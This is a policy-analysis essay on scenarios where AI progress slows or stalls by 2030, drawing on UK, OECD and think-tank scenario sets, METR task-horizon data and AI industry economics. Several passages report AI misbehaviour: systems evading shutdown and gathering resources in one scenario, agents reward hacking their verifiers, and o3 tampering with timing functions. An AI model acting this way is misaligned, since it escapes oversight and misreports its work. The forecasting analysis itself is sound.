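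Both futures include a market correction in 2028. In "Slow Burn", credit and business investment shrink and many start-ups collapse, but the largest technology companies cope and Britain avoids a recession. Developers then put more effort into turning existing models into products and competing on price. In "Open Frontier", businesses start the correction by switching to cheaper open-weight models, which reduces the value of the leading developers.

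The gap between open-weight and closed models narrows in both scenarios. The Government Office for Science points out that a six-month lag matters less when the best models are improving slowly. A model six months behind trails by 7.5 points if the best models gain 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, but by only 2.5 points if they gain 5 a year. Open models could therefore come closer to the frontier without their developers working any faster.

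Safety research fares worse than in the first edition, because investors' cutbacks affect it too. In the earlier account, safety researchers made breakthroughs during a financial crash that drove money out of the rest of the field. The newer account is more convincing, because extra time helps researchers only if they still have funding.

Even so, "Slow Burn" scores 4 out of 5 for security. Agents delete the wrong emails and attackers sometimes hijack them, but AI also helps defenders find and repair weaknesses, and defence generally keeps pace with attack. "Open Frontier" scores 2. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and criminals and governments use AI to run cyber campaigns that last for weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown. The two scenarios have the same capability score, so the Office evidently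 thinks that a slowdown does not make AI safe by itself and that safety also depends heavily on who has the models and what safeguards remain on them.

The scenarios also differ in how fast AI spreads. The Government Office for Science compares adoption in "Slow Burn" to electrification in the early twentieth century. Only a small proportion of firms integrate AI successfully, while public opposition, legal liability and unreliable systems hold the rest back. Job losses are mostly confined to junior and routine roles. In "Open Frontier", AI spreads about as fast as the internet did in the early 2000s. Firms in technology, finance and professional services lay off junior staff and some middle managers. Most people who lose their jobs find others, often at much lower pay.

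### The floor rises

A capability score of 1 means different things in the two editions. In 2026 the Government Office for Science defined its scores relative to the present, and said that even a 1 means systems "substantially more capable than those available today". None of the five 2026 scenarios therefore describes a world in which the best models stay about as capable as they are now while their use spreads. Even where progress is slowest, it slows only after about two more years of rapid gains.

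An annex to the second edition matches each new scenario with the closest one from the first edition. It pairs "Slow Burn" with "AI Disappoints" and "Open Frontier" with "AI Wild West". The table compares the lowest capability level in each edition, and its first column of findings also draws on the first edition's definition of low capability.

| Ability in 2030 | First edition: "AI Disappoints" | Second edition: "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" |
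|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | Struggles with tasks that have many steps | Completes tasks in software and similar fields that take an experienced person days |
| Initiative | Mostly responds to requests | Deals with people and services on a user's behalf |
| Agents | Semi-autonomous, in the few organisations able to install them | Groups of agents plan, delegate and check each other's work |
| Supervision | Usually close | Intermittent |
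| Accuracy | Errors remain a risk where facts matter | Better than in 2026, but not fully reliable |
| AI research | No self-improvement | Speeds up research without fully automating it |

The change of scale makes some of the scores misleading. The Government Office for Science says it lowered capability from 3 in "AI Wild West" to 1 in "Open Frontier" to show that progress had slowed. But the AI in "Open Frontier" appears to be more capable. It writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in several fields, while the first edition called its counterpart only "moderately capable". There are also plain errors, such as the access score for "Slow Burn", which is 2 in the annex but 3 in the scenario itself.

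### Whether the evidence justified the change

The Government Office for Science had to raise the minimum level of AI capability in its scenarios because AI had already passed much of the level described in "AI Disappoints", its 2023 slow-progress scenario. By 2026 developers were selling agents that could plan and carry out long tasks, so the best systems would have had to get worse to match that scenario in 2030. Outside funding for AI companies also more than tripled in 2025, according to figures the Office cites, whereas the scenario described investors pulling out that year.

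The 2023 scenario was more accurate about adoption. The Office reports that only about a quarter of firms used AI in 2026, and that fewer than a third of employees in those firms used it. The Office also acknowledges that developers still have no robust way to eliminate errors.

That justifies raising the floor to the level of 2026. Raising it further requires a reason to think that progress will continue for some years, and the Office's own review of the evidence is less confident about that. The review warns that public text written by humans may run out before 2030, that current model designs may have fundamental limitations, and that progress may slow if compute grows less quickly. It also notes that Taiwan makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips. Any of these problems could slow progress before 2028, and the conflict in "Open Frontier" could just as easily begin a year earlier.

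The Office says it replaced "AI Disappoints" because AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". That is a judgement about probability, although the Office says that estimating the likelihood of its scenarios is outside the report's scope. It adds that companies could find new uses for existing systems even without radical improvements in capability. This is a good reason to expect AI to remain useful during a stall, but it doesn't show that a stall won't happen.

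Measured by task length, the 2026 slow-progress scenario assumes less progress than it first appears to. The Office cites a doubling time of about seven months for the length of task that AI can complete. At that rate, METR's estimate of 12 hours in February 2026 would grow to about 350 hours by the end of 2028, or nearly nine weeks of full-time work. Yet the Office's summary of the slow trajectory has AI completing tasks that take an experienced person "days", which is much closer to METR's February 2026 estimate. Reliability may explain the discrepancy, since METR's estimate is based on a 50% success rate and a business needs a higher one. The Office also says it did not extrapolate from any single benchmark. If "days" is meant literally, most of the assumed improvement between 2026 and 2030 is in reliability and in the range of work AI can do.

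Many public-sector plans would depend on those qualities. Suppose a department plans to employ fewer caseworkers from 2029 because it expects AI agents to process routine files with only occasional help. Agents are good enough for this in all five scenarios. The plan might still fail in "Slow Burn", where liability rules or public hostility could prevent the department from using the agents, and it might respond by trying to change the law and build public trust. Neither remedy would help if the agents were no more reliable than in 2026, and the department wouldn't have learned this from testing its plan against the scenarios.

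The 2026 set should arguably have included a complete stall, because the point of a stress test is to find out what happens when a widely held assumption fails, and few assumptions about AI are as widely held as continued improvement. Hobbs and colleagues included a stall in the set they wrote for the OECD. A defender of the 2026 set could reply that five scenarios can't cover everything and that a complete stall is too unlikely to include. This reply has some support from METR, which later studied Anthropic and found no bottleneck that would stop progress within a year.

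Departments can fill the gap themselves. The Government Office for Science recommends testing plans against sudden shocks, including the failure of trends that people expect to continue. Its example is big technology companies losing their place at the frontier, but a department could also test its plans against AI ceasing to improve next year.

The one case study in the second edition suggests that departments may do the opposite. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning, using the three faster futures and leaving out both slow ones. It took high AI capability as a given and reasoned that the important question was how the country would deploy and govern advanced AI. This is a reasonable way to test whether hospitals could cope with very capable systems, but it can't show whether the department's plans depend on those systems arriving.

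### Slow progress and a later surprise

The second edition briefly looks ahead to 2040. In "Slow Burn", AI's economic legacy could be modest, like that of information technology in the 1990s, if the obstacles to adoption persist. If firms overcome them, growth would probably rise, and job losses might too. The Government Office for Science thinks slower progress could also help China overtake the United States, because China has advantages in energy and manufacturing and is already good at putting AI to use.

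The Office's most important warning is that slow progress could make institutions more likely to be "surprised" by a sudden breakthrough later. In "Slow Burn", the slowdown suggests that transformative AI requires a fundamentally new kind of model. Developers keep looking for one and might find a design that depends less on scale. The Office thinks organisations could use the extra years to prepare, but could equally be caught off guard.

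The Office doesn't explain why the surprise should be more likely after a slowdown than during steady progress, when institutions are also struggling to keep up, but its two editions contain parts of an explanation. Investors have cut safety research by 2030, and the first edition had already raised the possibility that governments would lose interest in regulating AI. There would also be less warning. Outsiders can now watch for the next generation of models by tracking chip purchases and data centre construction, but a breakthrough that needed less compute would leave fewer such signs.

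It is unclear how much time institutions would have. In its outlook for "Open Frontier", the Office says that transformative AI "may be developed within the decade", meaning the 2030s. A government that closed its AI safety programmes because of the 2030 slowdown might need them again within a few years, after the staff had found other work.

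## The OECD's "Progress Stalls" scenario and its figures

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published a scenario in which AI progress stalls completely, a case the British scenarios leave out. Hobbs and colleagues released the working paper on 3 February 2026, using information available up to October 2025. In "Progress Stalls", the best AI systems stop improving soon after 2025. By 2030 they succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person four hours. METR's measurements show that this figure was out of date almost as soon as it was published.

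### AI in 2030 after a stall

The best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025, though developers have made them easier to use and built them into more products. They handle short, clearly defined tasks in text, speech, images and video. People still have to write detailed prompts, supply the background and check the work, because the systems make things up and lose track of longer tasks. They can do some university mathematics but struggle with unfamiliar problems. Their only memory is saved notes and the large amount of text they can process at once. Robots manage only simple tasks in tightly controlled settings, unless developers have trained them extensively for a more complicated one.

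Hobbs and colleagues describe several ways progress could stall. Larger models and more training in reasoning could stop producing gains, developers could run short of compute or data, or investors could pull out. Public caution or government policy could also stall progress, deliberately or not. In the main version, no new idea as important as the transformer (the 2017 design behind modern language models) comes along to restart progress. A shortage of money can end when investors return, but a limit in the design of current models lasts until someone invents a better design. Because the scenario combines these causes, a government can't use it to judge how long a stall would last.

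The OECD rates AI on nine capability indicators from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. In the "Progress Stalls" scenario, none of the scores changes by 2030. Language, creativity, vision, and "knowledge, learning and memory" stay at 3. Social interaction, problem solving, physical manipulation, robotic intelligence, and "metacognition and critical thinking" stay at 2. The last of these covers how well a system monitors its own reasoning and judges what it knows.

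Hobbs and colleagues give the change "from 2025" as about zero, but the scores they start from describe AI in late 2024, before GPT-5. Either the large benchmark gains of 2025 didn't raise any indicator by a full point, which is possible on a scale with only five steps, or nobody had updated the scores.

Each of the scenario's two variants raises a single score from 2 to 3. "AI as a Narrow Tool" raises the score for problem solving. Reinforcement learning produces better systems for coding, proving theorems, supporting medical diagnosis or designing materials, but their skill doesn't carry over to other work, and they can't link tasks to reach a larger goal. "Simple AI Agents" raises the score for metacognition instead. Agents can pick out relevant details, check their own progress and carry out simple computer tasks with acceptable reliability, as well as harder ones in fields with plenty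 of training data, such as software. They still have few original ideas. The agents that developers were selling in 2026 already look more like this variant than the main scenario.

In "Progress Slows", the scores for language, social interaction, problem solving and metacognition each rise by one point by 2030. AI makes far fewer factual errors and reasons like a researcher in structured fields such as mathematics. It is a useful assistant on well-defined computer tasks that take a person hours or days, although people still review important decisions. It remains weak at learning new skills after deployment. Both robotics scores stay at 2, so for factory planning the scenario differs little from "Progress Stalls".

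### The case for and against a stall

Some of the evidence for a stall comes from pretraining. On a site where people choose between two models' answers, users did not prefer GPT-4.5 to an updated GPT-4o, although OpenAI charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's output. But GPT-4.5 scored substantially higher on a range of benchmarks, so the users' choices may reflect what they notice as much as what the model could do.

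Training in reasoning might not generalise well beyond subjects such as mathematics and coding, and it can't keep growing at its recent pace. Hobbs and colleagues report that the compute devoted to it was growing about tenfold a year. They expected it to catch up with developers' total training compute around 2026 and then grow only as fast as that total, about fourfold a year. Fourfold growth is still fast, so this is a better argument for a slowdown than for a stall. Their warning that AI might not make software developers or the wider economy much more productive also supports a slowdown better than a stall, unless investors respond by withdrawing most of their money.

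The main argument against a stall is that researchers keep finding more efficient methods. From 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued for five years, a developer could achieve results that would have taken about 180 times as much compute at the start. Progress would therefore plateau only if scaling failed and researchers also stopped finding better methods. The two may be linked, because some of the most important methods seem to help large models a great deal but small ones only a little. Hobbs and colleagues also think that even disappointing returns from scaling would probably produce some incremental improvement, so progress could slow without stopping.

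The experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted seem to have agreed. The abilities they expected AI to have in 2030 matched "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues", the scenario in which rapid gains continue. Some also thought a stall plausible. Hobbs and colleagues left open a range of outcomes, from a plateau at about the 2025 level to AI that broadly surpasses people.

That range also reached the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of AI risks chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The OECD says the paper by Hobbs and colleagues contributed "empirical foresight" to the Safety Report's assessment. Bengio was also one of the nine experts interviewed for the OECD paper, and members of the Safety Report's writing team commented on it. The two documents' agreement that a plateau is plausible therefore shouldn't count as two independent judgements.

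### Where the task lengths come from

To make the scenarios concrete, Hobbs and colleagues extended METR's estimates of 50% time horizons in seven fields to mid-2030. In "Progress Stalls", each horizon doubles once and then stops growing.

| Kind of task | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time | 2030, "Progress Stalls" | 2030, "Progress Slows" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 7 months | 4 hours | 2 days |
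| Scientific questions | 741 minutes | 2.5 months | 1 day | Over 1 month |
| Mathematics | 119 minutes | 2.9 months | 3 hours | 17 days |
| Driving without human help | 93 minutes | 20 months | 3 hours | 10 hours |
| Using a computer by sight | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| Navigating websites | 2.5 minutes | 5 months | 4 minutes | 1 hour |
| Simulated robot arm | 1.8 minutes | 6 months | 3 minutes | 1 hour |

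The software figure is double GPT-5's 137 minutes. That comes to 274 minutes, or just over four and a half hours, rounded down to "4 hours". The mathematics figure was rounded down by more, from 238 minutes, two minutes short of four hours, to "3 hours".

The scenario allows every field a single doubling, so progress stops at different times in different fields. At 2025 rates, AI would reach its ceiling on scientific questions within three months and on driving after 20 months. None of the proposed causes of the stall explains this pattern. The rule is a simple way to get a number for each field, and Hobbs and colleagues call the exact projections illustrative.

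In "Progress Slows", each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. For software, the first takes 7 months, the second 9.1 and the third 11.8, so the time needed for n doublings is

T(n) = 7 × (1.3ⁿ − 1) / 0.3 months

Mid-2030 is about 56 months after October 2025. Four doublings take about 43 months and five take about 63, so there is time for four doublings and part of a fifth. The horizon therefore grows roughly 25-fold, to about 57 hours, which appears in the scenario as "2 days".

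Each day in these figures contains 24 working hours, so a person working eight hours a day would need about seven days to finish one of the slowdown's "2 days" tasks. Readers who assume eight-hour days will think the slowdown leaves AI much weaker than the figures imply. Hobbs and colleagues likewise count every hour in a month, which gives 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, while METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) counts a month as 167 working hours.

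The OECD paper also contains some plain errors. One passage gives GPT-5's horizon as 217 minutes instead of 137, perhaps because METR reported it as 2 hours and 17 minutes. The driving figures don't follow from the stated method. A horizon of 93 minutes that doubles every 20 months would reach about 11 hours by mid-2030 with no slowdown, but the paper gives 10 hours for the slowdown and a full day for uninterrupted progress.

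### How long the four-hour ceiling lasted

METR had already published a higher figure for software before the OECD paper came out. On 19 December 2025 it added Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported the model's horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes (289 minutes). That is 15 minutes above the unrounded ceiling of 274, on the same tasks METR had used for GPT-5. The margin means little by itself, because the 95% confidence interval ran from under 2 hours to more than 20.

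METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses the enlarged set of tasks, estimates Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. It also raises GPT-5's estimate from 138 minutes to 214. The stall allows one doubling from GPT-5's level, so the equivalent ceiling on the new tasks is 428 minutes, which is above Opus 4.5's estimate. The 320 minutes is a clearer breach only of the old ceiling, which was based on GPT-5's earlier estimate.

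If METR's March correction lowered that estimate by the full 20%, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 256 minutes, above the four-hour ceiling printed in the paper but below the unrounded figure of 274 minutes. Opus 4.5 had therefore probably passed the printed ceiling before the paper appeared, but it had not clearly doubled GPT-5's horizon.

Claude Opus 4.6 removed much of that doubt. METR added the model on 20 February 2026, 17 days after the OECD released the paper. Its corrected horizon is just under 12 hours, more than three times GPT-5's. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests how much this estimate depends on METR's methods. Leaving out the tasks METR has made public cut it to 7 hours and 11 minutes (431 minutes), almost exactly the restated ceiling. The drop came almost entirely from a few machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually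 well. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks. A further adjustment for errors in the task lengths, which METR considers very uncertain, lowered the estimate to 5 hours and 20 minutes.

The least favorable reading of the evidence thus puts Opus 4.6 above the printed ceiling but below the restated one. By May that reading mattered less, because METR's measurement of Claude Mythos Preview had reached 16 hours, the limit of what METR can measure reliably and more than twice the restated ceiling.

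AI progress has also been faster than in the "Progress Slows" scenario. If that scenario's calculation starts from GPT-5's revised time horizon of 214 minutes, AI reaches 12 hours around the end of 2026. By METR's central estimate, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

The evidence is less clear at higher reliability. Hobbs and colleagues put GPT-5's horizon at an 80% success rate at 26 minutes, so one doubling would give 52. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.5's was only 27 minutes. A firm that needed four successes in five would have noticed almost no progress between the two models. METR's March figures imply about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, but they are based on the newer tasks, so the comparison with 52 is rough. METR's method also tends to understate 80% horizons. When a model fails a few very easy tasks, the fitted curve becomes too shallow, which lowers the estimate at 80% and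 raises the one at 50%.

### What the test leaves standing

These results refute only the scenario's ceiling for software. They don't show whether AI will stay at three-minute tasks with a simulated robot arm. Even for software, there were few measurements near the ceiling. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks took people between one and four hours, and that their topics were public, so a developer could unintentionally train towards them. Of the 31 tasks above eight hours, METR had measured human times for just 5 and used estimates for the rest.

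A longer time horizon doesn't mean that people can hand the work over to AI. METR notes that some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile, and that most projects that take people months require collaboration, which its tasks don't test. The scenario's description of AI that needs detailed prompting and constant checking could remain accurate for many jobs even after its four-hour figure has proved wrong.

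A later plateau is still possible. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then stop. Applying their rule of one doubling to Opus 4.6's 12 hours gives 24 hours, or three eight-hour working days. A ministry preparing for a stall should start from a figure like that, because a plan built around the original four hours would assume weaker AI in 2030 than firms could already buy in 2026.

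## The "Plateau" scenario and what a stall does to the AI industry

A ministry planning for a stall also needs some idea of which companies would still be selling AI, and at what price. The "Plateau" scenario in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) bears on both. It narrates a stall year by year from mid-2025 to 2029, with fictional companies that gamble, fail and copy one another. It has two endings, and in one the stall is over by late 2027.

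The Centre for Future Generations, the European think tank behind the story, built five scenarios much as the British government built its own. It chose nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents become economically useful, and considered all 512 combinations of answers. It discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and gave no probabilities. Its evidence stops in April 2025. Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who later wrote the OECD paper, were among the outside experts who contributed, so the think tank's stall scenario and the OECD's aren't independent evidence that a stall is plausible.

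### Four assumptions

In "Plateau", developers run out of high-quality text. Once models have trained on all the good text on the internet, extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns, and synthetic data is expensive and adds little. The Centre would consider this "data wall" breached if developers increased their supply of useful text at least fivefold. If model size grows in step with data, five times the text supports about 25 times the compute, which is only a little over two years of growth at fourfold a year.

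Agents also remain unreliable. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, using programs called verifiers to check whether an attempt succeeded. Agents often learn to pass the check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Each field needs its own verifier, and what an agent learns in one field doesn't carry over well to others.

The scenario also assumes that firms take years to adopt AI for complicated work, because each installation needs customisation, security reviews and staff training. It assumes too that investors, who had expected a rapid economic transformation and are worried about geopolitics, stop paying for huge new data centres.

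Because the scenario has so many causes, it can't isolate what happens when scaling itself stops producing worthwhile gains. The Centre for Future Generations assumes that the largest training run grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in "Plateau", compared with 3.5 in its fastest scenario, and that the growth slows over time. Developers in the scenario therefore have less compute than they might have had, and they also get less out of it.

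### From reasoning models to a last gamble

The scenario opens in mid-2025 with reasoning models that are good at mathematics and code but still predict that bowling balls float. General-purpose agents are slow and expensive because they must keep capturing the user's screen, and they get sidetracked by irrelevant web pages. Specialised agents do better, and by late 2025 accountants use them every day to reconcile financial statements. The big developers are running short of training data, and a trade war between the United States and China makes American data centres more expensive. European countries take the opportunity to invest. By the end of the year, one EU country's leading AI company almost matches the American and Chinese frontrunners.

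By mid-2026 the largest public models have been trained with well over 10^27 arithmetic operations, more than 100 times as many as GPT-4, because investors paid for the data centres before the downturn. Most AI chips are now used for post-training. Coding agents write many of the verifiers, but these are even easier for agents to cheat than the ones people write.

By late 2026, progress has slowed further, and developers turn to making models smaller. They use distillation, training small models to imitate large ones, and capable chatbots eventually run offline on phones and laptops. The biggest companies sell office software designed to make it hard for customers to switch. Some firms publish the weights of older or smaller models, which volunteers adapt to particular languages and communities.

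In early 2027 FrontierAI, the fictional market leader, starts one last huge training run. The run uses five times the compute of any public model so far and a new method that combines next-word prediction with reinforcement learning. If it fails, FrontierAI will follow its competitors and focus on turning existing models into products.

### One training run, two endings

In "A Bright Winter", the run produces a disappointing agent, only slightly more reliable and better at planning than the last. FrontierAI's chief executive lets slip that an "AI winter" may be starting. AI shares plunge, funding rounds collapse, and start-ups close or become consultancies. Daily life still improves. Coding assistants, research tools and digital companions each have tens of millions of users, open models keep prices low, and doctors learn to check AI's diagnoses against their own. Cybercrime rises, but large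 organisations defend themselves well. Investors cautiously return during 2028.

Özcan and colleagues write that scaling laws "appear to have hit a ceiling" in this ending, but the result they describe could occur even if the laws still held. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, five times the compute removes only about 8% of a model's reducible error, so investors could panic over a result the law predicted.

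In "Decentralised Mayhem", the same run succeeds. FrontierAI's agent works reliably for much longer, and rivals hire away its researchers to learn how. Four months later OmniAI, an American open-weight developer, has a comparable model. It publishes the weights with safeguards meant to survive malicious retraining, but withholds the software that turns the model into an agent. Volunteers soon replace the missing software. A research group defeats the safeguards in December 2027 without weakening the model, and criminals use uncensored copies to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments. By mid-2028, small firms are paying closed-model companies for protection.

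Only one of the two endings of "Plateau" is therefore a lasting stall. In "Decentralised Mayhem", the pause lasts less than a year, and the danger comes from progress resuming while governments treat the breakthrough as an isolated success. A planner who wants to test a policy against a lasting stall should use only "A Bright Winter". The planner also couldn't tell from the two endings what caused the difference between them, because FrontierAI changed both its compute and its method.

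The Centre also left out futures in which strong open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. It says it did this because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because the benign version is unlikely. The disastrous ending is a useful test of a country's defences, but it is not evidence of how open models usually turn out.

Governments in the scenario respond by banning the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That limit would have been too high to stop the release of Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot published in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that its training used about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, roughly a seventeenth of the limit.

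### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The stall did not happen when predicted. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared.

The funding drought didn't happen either. Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon, the four largest spenders, planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77% more than the year before (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*).

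Europe did not catch up. The obvious candidate for the company in the story is the French company Mistral. Its best model of 2025 in Epoch AI's table scored 135.3, which the leading model had already passed in September 2024. By December 2025 the best American model had scored 155.1, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached 146.5.

Few developers disclose their training compute, so the claim about it is harder to check. Epoch AI gives a speculative estimate of 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That is half of 10^27 and about 24 times the figure for GPT-4.

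Özcan and colleagues were right about small models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B scored 145.0 in April 2026, slightly more than the best model had scored in March 2025. It has 35 billion parameters, which take up about 17.5 gigabytes at four bits each, so a well-equipped laptop can hold it.

They were also right that agents cheat their verifiers. The Centre for Future Generations recounts that, before the scenario begins, METR had caught OpenAI's o3 tampering with timing functions to make its programs appear faster. Reward hacking evidently hasn't stopped progress on tasks with good verifiers, though we can't tell from Epoch AI's index whether the skills carry over to other work.

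### Why followers would catch up

The failed dates don't affect the scenario's account of the industry, which would apply to a stall in any year. Part of that account is that the leading developers lose their lead. As the Government Office for Science pointed out, a fixed lag in months means a smaller gap in ability when the leader slows down:

gap = annual gain × lag in months / 12

Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. That gap equals about 4.7 points when the frontier rises by 14 points a year, but it would equal only 1 point if the frontier rose by 3 points a year. If every five points doubles the time horizon, a 4.7-point lead lets a model handle tasks almost twice as long. A 1-point lead lets it handle tasks about 15% longer, which few customers would pay much extra for.

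This sum understates the present gap, which Epoch AI measured directly at 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 7 to 11. Epoch had estimated the lag by counting an open model as level with a closed one whenever the difference wasn't statistically significant. When it required the open model to score higher, the lag became six months, which is equivalent to 7 points. The true gap may be larger still, because open-weight developers seem to optimise more for public tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

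A model can also be only a few months behind the leader and still score much lower, if the leader has just jumped ahead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model had reached 60.

Progress at the frontier has slowed once before, and followers narrowed the gap. The table lists Epoch AI's index scores for several prominent open-weight models and for the best model available when each came out.

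| Date | Best model | Open-weight model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | GPT-4, 126.2 | Llama 2-70B, 113.6 | 12.6 |
| July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | Llama 3.1-405B, 129.0 | 1.0 |
| December 2024 | o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | 9.6 |
| January 2025 | o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 3.0 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 5.2 |

In the year to July 2024 the frontier rose by only 3.8 points, while Meta's Llama models gained 15.4. OpenAI's o1 then reopened the gap, and DeepSeek closed most of it again within weeks by releasing its own reasoning model. So the formula may overstate leaders' advantage, since the lag itself can shrink when they slow down. But this precedent might not apply in a stall that frightened investors, because followers might lack the money or the incentive to spend that Meta had in 2024.

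Followers can also make a lot of progress with little compute. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 about six months later with roughly 1/86 of the compute, though the compute figure for Grok 4 is a guess. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year. At that rate, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up in about two years if the leader stopped improving.

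How far the gap closes would depend on what caused the stall. If every developer had used up the same public text, they would all stop at about the same level, and better algorithms would only help the laggards reach that level more cheaply. If the next training run cost too much, the richest company could afford one more run than its rivals and would stay slightly ahead until they found a cheaper way. A company with valuable private data might keep its lead for longer.

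### Why the largest firms could still gain

In "A Bright Winter", AI becomes widely available while the industry shrinks. Özcan and colleagues expect only the biggest companies, those with an established market share, their own infrastructure and deep ties to businesses and government, to be well placed to survive the crash. The British government's slow-progress scenarios include a similar market correction.

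The most immediate reason is that a developer losing money every year depends on investors, while Google or Microsoft can pay for AI out of profits from search, advertising or software. A lead in model quality offers little protection, since an independent laboratory with the best model could run out of cash before a software company with the fifth-best.

The established companies also have better access to customers. In "Big AI", another of the five scenarios, American incumbents use their control of chips, cloud computing, data partnerships and distribution to take over the business and consumer markets. A company that already supplies an employer's email and documents can add an assistant to them without finding a new customer. Özcan and colleagues assume that installation is slow, which would help the supplier further, because a customer that switched would have to repeat much of the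 customisation, security review and training.

A stall would weaken one barrier to entry described in "Big AI", the billions needed to train a frontier model. That cost keeps newcomers out only while frontier models keep improving. Once they stop, newcomers have a fixed level of performance to match, and each improvement in algorithms makes it cheaper to reach.

Open-weight developers also need funding, and some would fail. But their published models would remain available, keep competing with other developers' models, and go out of date more slowly than they do now. The Centre for Future Generations expects open-weight developers to have more trouble staying near the frontier when progress is fast, because closed labs can use their own AI to pull further ahead.

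### Profits when training stops

A stall could make AI developers profitable, because they would have less reason to spend money training a new model if it would hardly be better than the last. Suppose a developer earns 100 from customers and spends 50 on running its models for them and 80 on training. It loses 30, but if it cut training to 10, it would make a profit of 40.

But the same stall lets competitors catch up. If they force the developer to cut its prices by 40%, its revenue falls to 60 and its profit disappears. Prices have been falling much faster than that. According to Epoch AI figures cited by the Centre for Future Generations, the price of using a model of a given ability fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the ability. Developers have been able to offset this by releasing better models and charging more for them. In a stall, they would have to rely on lower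 running costs and much higher sales of their existing models.

OpenAI's finances show why the saving matters. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that OpenAI took in between €6.5 billion and €7.4 billion in 2024, including about €4.6 billion from ChatGPT subscriptions. It still spent more than it earned, and some estimates put its first positive cash flow as late as 2029. The Centre attributes this to heavy investment in growth and new products, some of which OpenAI could cut if better models were out of reach. These totals don't separate training from running costs, so they can't show that OpenAI would have made a profit without training. They are also out of date, since by August 2026 Anthropic alone was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $65 billion a year, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article from the research firm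 SemiAnalysis.

A laboratory also could not stop paying for everything it had bought for training, because data centres cost money whether or not anyone uses them. Their owners could use the chips to serve customers instead, and in "Plateau" demand for inference keeps growing through the downturn. But if several companies did this at once, they would add a lot of capacity to the market and push prices down further.

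Each company also has a reason not to stop training first, since it could lose its customers within months if a rival finds a way forward. FrontierAI gambles in 2027, when its competitors have already turned to products, and in "Decentralised Mayhem" the gamble succeeds. Companies would save large amounts only once most of them believed the stall was real. In "A Bright Winter", most companies come to believe this after FrontierAI's gamble fails, and nobody trains a new large-scale model in 2028.

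### Which effect wins where

Falling prices should be the main effect of a stall on the sale of plain model access, which software developers buy by the token. Developers can often switch models with small changes to their programs, and they can test the alternatives on their own work. Competition is already strong. Cloutier and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's sales still grew enormously, so many customers pay for a better closed model while there is one. A stall would remove most of the reason to do so, which makes companies that sell little besides model access the most exposed.

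Open-weight models should also do well wherever customers want to keep data on their own machines. European governments in "Decentralised Mayhem" hesitate to restrict them because public services use them to protect sensitive data. A hospital with such data needs a model that is good enough and stays under its control, and a stall would give it years to install one.

Consolidation is more likely in office software and in agents that work across a firm's internal systems, because customers there pay for security, support and integration as well as the model. If every supplier has an equally good model, customers will choose based on those other services, which established software companies already provide. Cloud computing should consolidate too, because large open-weight models need data centres just as closed ones do. Cloud companies can profit from hosting open models even if those models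 ruin the AI laboratories.

Cybersecurity may remain a market for the best closed models for a time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index in October 2026, trailed the closed frontier by six to seven months. In "Decentralised Mayhem", OmniAI needs only four months to catch up. A defender loses more than most customers by using the second-best model, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness that the defender's model missed. If attackers had free models nearly as good as the best paid ones, small firms would probably pay for even a narrow advantage, as they do in the story.

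## Worlds where today's AI spreads but does not improve

Cheap models from many suppliers would do little for the wider economy unless people found more uses for them. If the best models stopped improving now, as they do in the OECD's "Progress Stalls" scenario, the economic effect would depend on how much more useful work existing models could do. Some researchers think these models could keep changing the economy for decades, because firms have barely begun to use AI. Others think the models lack abilities that most jobs require and wouldn't gain them with more time.

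People often conflate two versions of this scenario that lead to very different amounts of automation. Developers might stop training new models entirely, or they might find no better algorithms but keep training models on new data.

### From invention to diffusion

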